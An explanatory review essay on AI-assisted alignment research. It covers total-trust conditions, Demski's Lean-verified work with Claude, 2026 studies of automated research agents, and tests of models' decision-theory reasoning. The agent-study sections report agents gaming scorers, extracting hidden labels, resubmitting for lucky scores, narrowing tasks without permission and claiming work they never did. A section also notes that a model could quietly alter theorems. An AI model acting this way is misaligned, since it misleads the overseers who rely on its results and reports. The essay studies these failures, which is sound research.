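Copying an expert's probabilities once you learn them is the obvious rule, but it fails when experts are unsure how good their own opinions are. Suppose either *a* or *b* is true, and you think they are equally likely. If *a* is true, the expert gives *a* 90%, and if *b* is true, the expert gives *b* 80%. Once you hear "90% for *a*", you can be certain of *a*, so you shouldn't copy the 90%. But you should clearly let this expert bet for you.

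A popular repair is to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning what their own opinion was. This test is too weak, because an "anti-expert" who gives 80% to whichever possibility is false would still pass it. They would correct themselves on learning their own opinion, but if they place your bets before that, they will lose every one.

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition called total trust. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

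*E*<sub>you</sub>(*X* | *E*<sub>expert</sub>(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

Here *E* is an expectation, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If you learn that the expert expects *X* to be at least *t*, you should expect it to be at least *t* too. The anti-expert fails this condition. Let *X* be 1 if *a* is true and 0 otherwise. The anti-expert's estimate of *X* reaches 0.8 only when *a* is false, so if you learn that it has, your own estimate is 0. Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert if and only if you would be willing to let them make any decision for you.

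Finding the right condition took some work. Dorst had earlier conjectured that a similar rule was enough if it applied just to probabilities, including conditional ones, instead of to all quantities. His co-authors found a counterexample by computer. In it, you give three possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and a bet pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on which is true. The expert satisfies the narrower rule but will take the bet in all three cases, while you expect to lose 0.26 on it. Both versions of the rule look sensible in English, and a proof that used the wrong one would not have revealed the mistake.

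In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) apply the condition to AI. They say total trust is rare in practice even when the AI shares your values, and that if its values may differ, being willing to hand over every decision requires near-perfect alignment.

Trusting an AI with a narrow set of decisions requires less. Suppose you think rain is 50% likely, and someone will offer you a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price you don't know yet. An AI will say the chance of rain is either 60% or 40%, but you believe it is so underconfident that 60% means certain rain and 40% means certain dry weather. Whatever the price, you can expect to do at least as well by letting the AI decide whether to buy. But you would still disagree with some of its choices. If the ticket cost 90 cents, the AI would refuse it even after saying 60%, although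 you would then know that the ticket would pay $1.

Herrmann and colleagues add that an AI may run into decisions you would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. Good judgement on familiar problems may not be enough for those.

### How Demski worked with Claude

When he wrote the post, Demski had been doing what he calls "vibe research" for about two months. Anson Berns had joined him after coming to his office hours, and they talked weekly. They wanted to translate the philosophers' results into the setting of logical induction, then test specific proposals for trustworthy AI against the resulting condition. Berns worked mainly on negative results and Demski on positive ones. They also exchanged raw chats, so that Demski could have a model summarise whatever interested him most instead of relying on someone else's summary.

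Demski mostly used Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 for an occasional second opinion. He asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, but he had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements. He studied the arguments in mathematical English, as he would study a paper. He checked the Lean proofs by asking an AI how they had gone and whether they covered the claims in the English version.

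Several times this exposed big gaps between the claim and what Lean had verified, and Demski assumes there are others he has not found. The method is weaker than reading the statements, because a model that misunderstood a definition when writing the Lean code may misunderstand it again when asked about the code. Lorell's theorem is more trustworthy, because a reader could compare it with a formal statement written without AI.

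Demski was not confident that AI had made him faster. The comparison was hard because he spent more of his attention on intuitions and less on the mathematics. He did think Claude Opus 4.8 had passed some kind of tipping point, because he could now keep making progress.

Some of that progress came from putting off the work of understanding the results. By the time of the post, Demski had spent a couple of weeks going back over them himself. He compares the backlog to technical debt, the extra work programmers create by taking shortcuts, and suggests the name "intellectual debt". His brother told him that "digging out of AI knowledge holes is a huge undertaking". Demski wanted to publish an account written and checked by a person, and expected a rough draft to take at least a couple more weeks. No such account seems to have appeared yet, so nobody outside the project can easily tell how many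 of the results will turn out to be correct.

### Who contributed what

Demski posed the question. The main definitions, logical inductors (2016) and total trust (2021), also came from people. Claude may deserve some credit for the definitions that connect the two, and it wrote the Lean versions. It also seems to have produced most of the proofs, which Demski was still working through. Demski judges relevance himself, and says that human discernment is still the bottleneck.

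The published chats could change this division. If Claude was the first to suggest an important definition, the transcript should show it, which is better evidence than most theorists have offered. But somebody would have to read a lot of text to find out, and Demski warns that some of it is probably slop. He invited others to continue the project and post their own full transcripts. The project doesn't meet the test for AI-originated progress unless other specialists take up one of Claude's ideas.

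The project fits part of Wentworth's prediction that AI would help experts first. Demski knew the subject well enough to doubt the formal results and catch some of the errors. One commenter on his post had used Claude to build tools for studying the inner workings of neural networks, despite having very little formal education in that field. The commenter spent many weeks finding and fixing bugs, but chose not to agonise over the details of the results. The tools may be sound, but a beginner is less able than an expert to tell.

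### A valid proof with a false assumption

Suppose an AI reads a large number of research proposals and rates 100 of them at least 90% likely to be safe. Accepting a safe proposal is worth +1 and accepting an unsafe one costs 4. If the person in charge totally trusts the AI, they should also think that each of these proposals is at least 90% likely to be safe. They should then expect to gain at least

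0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5

from each one, or 50 from all of them. In Lean, with *p* as the probability that a proposal is safe, the theorem and its proof take two lines:

```
theorem accept_gain (p : ℝ) (h : 9/10 ≤ p) :
    1/2 ≤ p * 1 + (1 - p) * (-4) := by linarith
```

The statement to be proved comes before `:=`, and the proof comes after it. Here the proof is a single call to a routine for simple inequalities. The assumption, labelled `h`, is that *p* is at least nine tenths. Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from this assumption.

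Now suppose that only 60 of the 100 proposals are safe. The average result of accepting one is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1.0

so accepting all of them loses 100. The theorem is still true, but the person was wrong to trust the AI. They would have needed at least 80 safe proposals to break even.

The error would be easy to find if somebody could tell afterwards which proposals were safe. Anyone who checked ten of the 100 at random would find nine or more safe only about 4% of the time, so they would probably notice the problem before accepting the rest. Conceptual research may have no such check. If the proposals are new accounts of what an AI's goals are, the person may have only the AI's rating and their own impression to judge them by.

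Demski's project is more ambitious than this example because he wants to show that certain AI designs would meet the condition, instead of assuming that an AI does. That would be real progress, but someone would still have to show that an actual AI resembled the design, and Lean can't check that either.

An assumption can also be so strong that almost nobody satisfies it. Let φ be the sentence "the AI will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If you learn that the AI gave φ at least 50%, you know that φ is false, so your own probability should be 0, but total trust would require it to be at least 50%. So you can't totally trust the AI about φ if you think there is any chance that it will give φ 50% or more.

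Garrabrant and colleagues faced the same problem with a reasoner's trust in its later self, and solved it by replacing the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. A model that copied the philosophers' condition into Lean with its sharp cutoff could prove impressive theorems that apply to hardly any reasoner. Demski would probably notice the mistake in English, but it would be in the Lean statements, which he had not read.

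### Reading the statement

Quinn and von Hippel (2026) give a similar warning about formal methods in *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*. They broadly agree that formal verification is an obvious use for AI, but think much of the discussion wrongly assumes that anything formal must be free of slop. They also point out that programmers often change what a program is supposed to do when they fix it, while someone repairing a proof has to keep the theorem the same. A broken proof is therefore harder to fix, and more likely to mean that the theorem is false. If nobody reads the statement, a model struggling with a proof can avoid this difficulty by changing the theorem or adding an assumption. Demski likewise notes how easy it is to fudge a result by adding assumptions.

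Miranda (2026) is more hopeful. *Asking the Right Question* proposes that software check the proof while people check the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has a very long proof but a short statement. Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof. By this standard, Demski had left to AI the part of the work that people most need to do themselves, though he had started doing it himself again.

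Miranda's example is favourable because mathematicians agreed long ago on what whole numbers and powers are. A new theory about agents brings its own definitions, and its theorems can't be understood without them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which studies programs that can read each other's source code, lists ten definitions that all its results depend on, including how to measure the length of a proof and what it means for a program to "play" an action. Ten is few enough for a careful reader to check, and the code restates them all in one file. But the reader has to know the subject, and each definition is another place where the formal and informal versions can differ.

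Some researchers now make this reading easier. *Learn then Bet* (2026) sets out its assumptions and guarantees next to their Lean versions, without the proofs. A tool called Comparator then checks that the finished proofs prove the same statements using the same definitions, so a model can't change them unnoticed. This check also protects against `sorry`, a keyword that makes Lean treat an unfinished part of a proof as done, as *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) explains. An appendix to *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) lists where the formal statements differ from the paper's text. Demski's project could adopt any of these practices, and I think a list of definitions would help most, because it would show other theorists what to argue about.

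### From the theorem to real systems

Even if the English and the Lean agreed perfectly, Demski would still have to judge whether the English captures his intuitions and whether those intuitions are right about the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes a similar chain in software, from the properties people want, through the specification and the program, to what happens in reality. Each gap in the chain is a substantial difficulty for formal methods.

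Demski lists several shortcomings of his model. It gives what he considers the wrong answer to Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. In the puzzle, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would not take a second box, which contains $1,000. An agent in Demski's model takes both boxes and will probably get just the $1,000. The model also leaves out "updatelessness", the idea that an agent should sometimes follow the plan it would have chosen before it learned its present situation.

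Another omission is self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose an AI predicts that a bank will fail, its customers believe the prediction and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The prediction was accurate, but people would have been better off if nobody had trusted it. The condition for trust is that the AI's estimates are good, and this one was.

Demski also calls his approach an "outer-alignment scheme only". It addresses what developers should train an AI to do, but not whether the trained AI would end up pursuing that goal. For example, his model does not cover deceptive alignment.

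The results still have some value, since theorists usually start with simple models. But readers used to be able to treat elaborate mathematics as some evidence that the writer had thought hard about the problem. Demski gives the example of an economist's model. An AI like Claude can now produce the same kind of mathematics for someone who hasn't thought hard. Reviewers of AI-assisted theory have therefore lost one of their quick signs of quality, just as they have much more of it to review.

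## Experiments with AI research agents

Demski and the other theorists steered their models closely, so their experience shows little about how an AI would handle a research problem on its own. Several groups tested this in 2026 with research agents, which are language models that plan, run code and write up their work over many steps with little human input. The agents did very well on two sets of alignment problems with a numerical score, but badly on research questions without one. None of these trials seems to have involved agent foundations or the philosophy of alignment, so they are only indirect evidence about conceptual work.

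### A weak teacher and a strong student

To study how people might supervise an AI more capable than they are, researchers use a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels examples, with many mistakes, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They want the stronger model to use what it has already learned instead of copying the mistakes.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to a team of Claude agents. Leike was one of the authors. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

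PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. With the made-up figures above, that increase in PGR would raise the student's accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%.

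Some of the agents' methods took approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, but they worked. One method kept only the training examples whose labels fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar texts, and it scored 0.75. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and check the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. Leike had hoped for this in 2022, although here the researchers already knew from a score which methods were worth reading.

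The comparison with people is rough, because the two authors tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked to the program that scored them on the test data. They chose whatever scored best, so 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on new examples.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the ideas on mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

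Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been noise. The shorter account calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had not drawn out Sonnet 4's own opinions well enough, and thought that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents had worked on.

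### The same score for a different problem

People chose the problem and how to score the results. They also gave each agent a rough starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example received. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They still scored nearly three times as high as the two authors, but well below 0.97.

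Wen and colleagues describe several agents that replaced the problem with an easier one, but none that questioned whether the score captured the problem. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and picked that answer. On the coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs instead. Agents also extracted the correct labels from the scoring program by changing their answer to one test question, submitting everything again, and checking whether the score went up.

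None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, and used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game. The tricks raised the score without teaching anyone how to supervise a stronger model. A score raised by a trick looked the same as one raised by real progress, so a person who understood the purpose of the experiment had to notice the difference.

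### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on a wider range of problems. For each of ten common failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the failure out of a small open model. They worked for up to 48 hours and could train the model for about 30 minutes per attempt.

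Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the agents tried to close the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get zero, while an ordinary average would give it 53%. The table shows Chen and colleagues' figures for how much of the gap the best method closed.

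| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Agrees to a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
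| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes about them | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source in front of it does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
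| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These gains carried over better than those in April. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvement persisted in models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all audits where another AI tried to provoke the failure in conversation.

However, the methods made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. They also found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

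### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the team implemented and scored each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven failures, and the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average.

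Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents saw one after every attempt and could adjust. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues later retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping the word "reliably", and its abstract now calls the human methods "one-shot". They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

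They also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups began with the same survey of the published literature, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. The agents relied heavily on that literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed one approach from a 2023 paper. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues made two agents discard any method that an AI judge considered unoriginal. The judge rated the winning methods as more novel than the human ideas. In audits, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

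Another experiment resembles Leike's alignment MVP. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only some of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. By this measure, a less capable AI helped align a more capable one. But an agent needs a benchmark to optimise against, and Chen and colleagues worry that new or rare failures in future models may not have one.

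### Why a score matters so much

In 2022 Leike asked what the best of a million AI ideas would look like. The August study tried this on a small scale, and it worked because a program could sort through the attempts. If the agents had instead produced 1,601 definitions of what it means for an AI to have a goal, a theorist reading one an hour, 40 hours a week, would have needed about 40 weeks to get through them. Other theorists might well have disagreed about which were good, since experienced researchers in Baig and colleagues' study often disagreed even about empirical proposals.

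Reading an idea is also a poor way to find out whether it works. While developing their system, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many sounded principled but failed when the agents tried them. In an earlier study described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), human reviewers judged AI-written research ideas to be more novel than experts' ideas, but the advantage disappeared once people carried the ideas out. Conceptual ideas may have no experiment to test them, which is one reason Bowkis and colleagues fear that errors in automated alignment research could go unnoticed.

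Choosing a score also settles part of the conceptual question before any agent starts work. To measure deception, Chen and colleagues defined it as a model making statements it knows to be false, so the agents never had to decide whether the definition should also cover deceptive alignment.

Anthropic suggests that success on scored problems could eventually help with unscored ones. If agents found a method of weak-to-strong supervision that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. This is a sensible reason to study weak-to-strong supervision, but the weaker result on coding and the failure on Sonnet 4 suggest that nobody has such a method yet.

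### Agents that design the measure

Wen and colleagues expected the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing good evaluations. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could design evaluations too. They asked Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, to build a benchmark for research agents and improve it over ten rounds. A good benchmark has to be hard enough to show which systems are better, but it also has to be fair and measure something worthwhile.

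When the agent chose everything itself, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark, which left almost no room to measure improvement. In other runs, a person wrote a detailed plan and selected the sources. Opus 5 then scored 65.9 on a benchmark about whether an author's reply answers a reviewer's criticism, and 84.4 on one about avoiding research ideas that have already failed. When a person gave only a one-sentence description of each topic, Opus 5 scored 83.1 and 90.7 on the corresponding benchmarks.

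The detailed plans helped the agent most, so it seems to have needed guidance on how to measure something as well as on what to measure. AI judges also caught mistakes, such as a draft in which files meant to contain neutral evidence gave away the answers. But Li and colleagues made only one run without human direction, and they expect the results to change as models improve.

### Two unpublished papers

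In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each to an agent. Instead of using a fixed score, they had the researchers who wrote the original paper grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. These researchers had worked on the same question for months, so they could spot weaknesses that a hurried reviewer might miss. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agent could not look up the answers.

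The first question was whether people can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. For the second, the agent had to develop a detector that warns when a certain type of model, which makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. The agent also had to give a theoretical reason why its detector suited that type of model. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional money for computing.

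The agents handled the engineering without help, except for a bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 11 coworkers beforehand, and nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they gave the finished papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

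Kirgis and colleagues traced the rejections to five weaknesses:

- The agents misjudged what would count as an answer. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings.
- They did not respond creatively to criticism. An AI reviewer kept rejecting their drafts, and they mostly added caveats and made smaller claims.
- They rarely started again. The agent working on the detector had discarded six approaches within 14 hours and did not try a new one in the remaining days.
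- They managed their time and money badly. The agent working on personality planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five, and both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers were over the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection before any reviewer read them.

The agent working on the detector did reframe its problem. After its early attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. An impossibility result can be a contribution, as Pochuev's counterexample was, but this agent had tried only a few signals, and Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called its conclusion "a huge leap". The experiment's design may have encouraged the mistake, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had failed to find an answer.

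### What the rejected papers add

The rejected papers show that the agents had the technical skill to run almost any experiment they thought of, but were poor at deciding which experiment would settle the question and what a failure meant. A theorist has to make similar decisions when choosing or abandoning a definition, usually with less evidence.

The papers also give mixed evidence for the claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it. The AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. But they listed serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might be good enough to help train better research agents. But with only two papers, both bad, they couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

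Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close, and the team discloses this as a possible bias. The team also gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, to check whether a different system would do better. It found more realistic data but again ran experiments too small to settle the question, and it made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

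### Newer models and self-chosen questions

A larger trial from October 2026, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), included more recent models. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, suggested follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and set the conditions that each follow-up had to meet. The agents could read these conditions before they started. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met all its conditions.

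The AI judge found a breach of research integrity in 114 of the papers. The most common breaches were claims about work the agent had never done and numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. Newer models may therefore be more trustworthy, but the judge was also GPT-6 Astra, so it was grading its own papers along with the others. The standard was also strict, since a paper failed if it broke even one rule. Kirgis and colleagues had found no deliberate misrepresentation in their agents' final papers, so the problem may depend heavily on the task and on how closely somebody checks the work.

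Lee and colleagues also saw agents reduce the scope of their tasks without permission. This fits the other trials, where agents mostly made a problem easier when they changed it. A theorist may also need to simplify a question, since a simpler version is often the best place to start, but should say that the question has changed and explain why the simpler version is still worth answering.

Fujimura let agents choose their own research questions. In an early run with no set field, an agent picked a variation on the birthday problem, which concerns the probability that two people in a group share a birthday, and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours it had. In a later run on computer science, seven of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about storage, compression and similar limits, apparently because Fujimura's instructions had imposed such limits on the run. When a sentence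 or two about the field or the intended readers changed in the instructions, the agents often produced a completely different set of questions.

Fujimura then wrote a detailed procedure for choosing a question and asked for studies of societal problems. In five further runs, the agents chose their questions and completed their papers without research advice. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of an academic workshop, where researchers often present early work. These runs show that agents can choose and pursue research questions, but human specialists would have to judge whether the questions were worth asking.

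No comparable trial on theoretical or conceptual alignment research seems to have appeared by the end of October 2026. Kirgis and colleagues' method would suit such a trial because it doesn't need a score. Researchers could give an agent the question behind an unpublished agent foundations paper, without the paper's definitions, and then ask the authors whether they would use any of the agent's definitions.

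## Tests of philosophical and decision-theoretic reasoning in language models

Without such a trial, researchers can still test models on narrower skills that the philosophy of alignment requires. By August 2026 the best models were nearly perfect at working out what a given decision theory recommends, but they were still worse than experts at telling good philosophical objections from bad ones.

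### Newcomb's problem

The main test of decision theory builds on Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and which Demski thinks his model gets wrong. A player can take two boxes or only the opaque one. The other box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the player to take it alone.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
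| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can bring about. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case you get $1,000 more by taking both. Evidential decision theory also counts what your choice tells you about the world. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average

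0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

while people who take both average

$1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

so you should take one. The predictor only has to be right slightly more than 50% of the time for this argument to work.

Nozick remarked that almost everyone he asked about Newcomb's problem found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly over what it was. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, the largest group, about 39%, favored taking both boxes. Philosophers still disagree, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) adds to the dispute.

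*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem "Newcomblike" if an agent's action is evidence about things the action does not cause. AI systems could face such problems often, because developers can run many copies of one model, and what one copy does is evidence about what the others will do.

### Competence and leanings

In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Its current form, DTBench, has 537 questions, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test competence and have objectively correct answers. One might ask what causal decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is right only 60% of the time. The answer is still to take both boxes, and even someone convinced that taking one box is right should be able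 to give it. The other 130 questions record a model's leanings, such as which theory it agrees with, and have no correct answers.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the competence questions right, where guessing would get 40%. The model made about eight mistakes, so this part of the dataset can hardly distinguish the best models any more.

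Even competence questions need careful wording. In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking does no harm. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) concludes that evidential decision theory advises against smoking, since smoking is a sign that you have the gene. But some decision theorists think a more sophisticated evidential reasoner would smoke. Emery Cooper, another specialist, independently checked every answer in the DTBench key to avoid errors.

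A model's leanings might also affect its competence score. In a University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, models scored 93.8% on evidential questions and 48.7% on causal ones, perhaps because they sometimes gave the answer that matched their leanings instead of the one the theory implies. Fable's score suggests that the newest models rarely do this.

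Models lean strongly towards taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models were more likely to do so. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an informal test from 2025, found no exceptions. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* found the same in early 2026 with seven models from different companies.

The 2026 test also asked the models whether they would change their minds if the prize in the opaque box were $1,001 instead of $1 million. With a 99% reliable predictor, taking one box is worth about $991 on average and taking both about $1,010, so evidential reasoning favours taking both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to both boxes. Grok calculated nearly the same averages and still took one. The test's author saw this as a sign of principle, but none of the main theories supports Grok's choice at 99% reliability. Grok may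 simply have learned that "one box" is the answer to Newcomb's problem. The author asked each model only once or a few times, so the result is anecdotal, but it shows why a model's stated position is weak evidence of how it reasons.

### Changing a model's mind without an argument

Training can also shift a model's leanings between decision theories, as an experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* shows. In this dilemma, two copies of a model each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Evidential reasoning favours cooperating, because the other copy will probably do the same, while causal reasoning favours defecting, because a copy gains a point by defecting whatever the other does.

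The experimenters took 16 attempts at a time and rewarded each with the average score it would get against the other 15. If eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator averages about −0.07 points and a defector about 1.07, so training reinforces defection. Yet the attempts would average 1 point each if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected.

After 70 training steps on variations of this game, Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal, and two changed the other way. The experimenters designed the game to make the effect easy to see, and they expect ordinary training to shift models less consistently.

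Kimi changed its position because of a scoring rule, without being given any new argument about rationality, so agreement among models is poor evidence that their position is right. For comparison, the experimenters asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for their preferred theory 100 times each, and both chose functional decision theory every time. This theory, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. It recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but also smoking in the lesion problem. The models may have chosen it because of the arguments for it, or they may have picked it up from LessWrong, where it is popular.

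### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophers rarely settle their debates, but people on both sides often agree about which arguments matter. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) used this agreement to build a test in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected short texts defending positions on topics such as AI safety, ethics and voting, along with criticisms of each text. They rated each criticism from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central the disputed point was and how successfully the criticism attacked it.

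One text contains an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One criticism of the argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this criticism overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The criticism is bad because the premise only reports a belief, and you can accept the premise while thinking Aunt Dahlia is wrong. A better criticism is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same experts rated that one between 0.95 and 1.

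To measure how closely experts agree, four to six people rated 52 criticisms separately and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. On a measure where 0 means identical ratings, their first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. Ratings from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from that average by 0.17. The raters came to agree closely on the strength of one criticism even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. Three large disagreements remained, including one over how compelling an intuition was.

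This agreement is much higher than Baig and colleagues found among safety researchers judging research proposals. But there were few raters, and several had built the dataset together. The larger 2026 version has 1,461 criticisms of 560 texts, and Cooper rated all but 16 of the criticisms. A model that shared her blind spots would score better than one that noticed them. Yudkowsky feared a similar problem when he imagined training an AI on the verdicts of essay judges. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

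About half of the criticisms in the 2025 version came from models, and these were disproportionately weak. The raters could not see who had written a criticism, though they could often guess. Sometimes a model made a correct point, seemingly by accident, and then showed in the next few sentences that it had not understood the point. A reader who stopped after the first sentence might therefore give the model too much credit. The researchers chose many of the model-written criticisms because AI judges disagreed about their quality, so these criticisms are not a fair sample of AI arguments.

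### The combined score

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines this test with two others. Argument ratings count for 60% of the index, and DTBench's competence questions count for 20%. Epoch AI explains that the argument-rating score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, a model with perfect judgement would probably score about 85.

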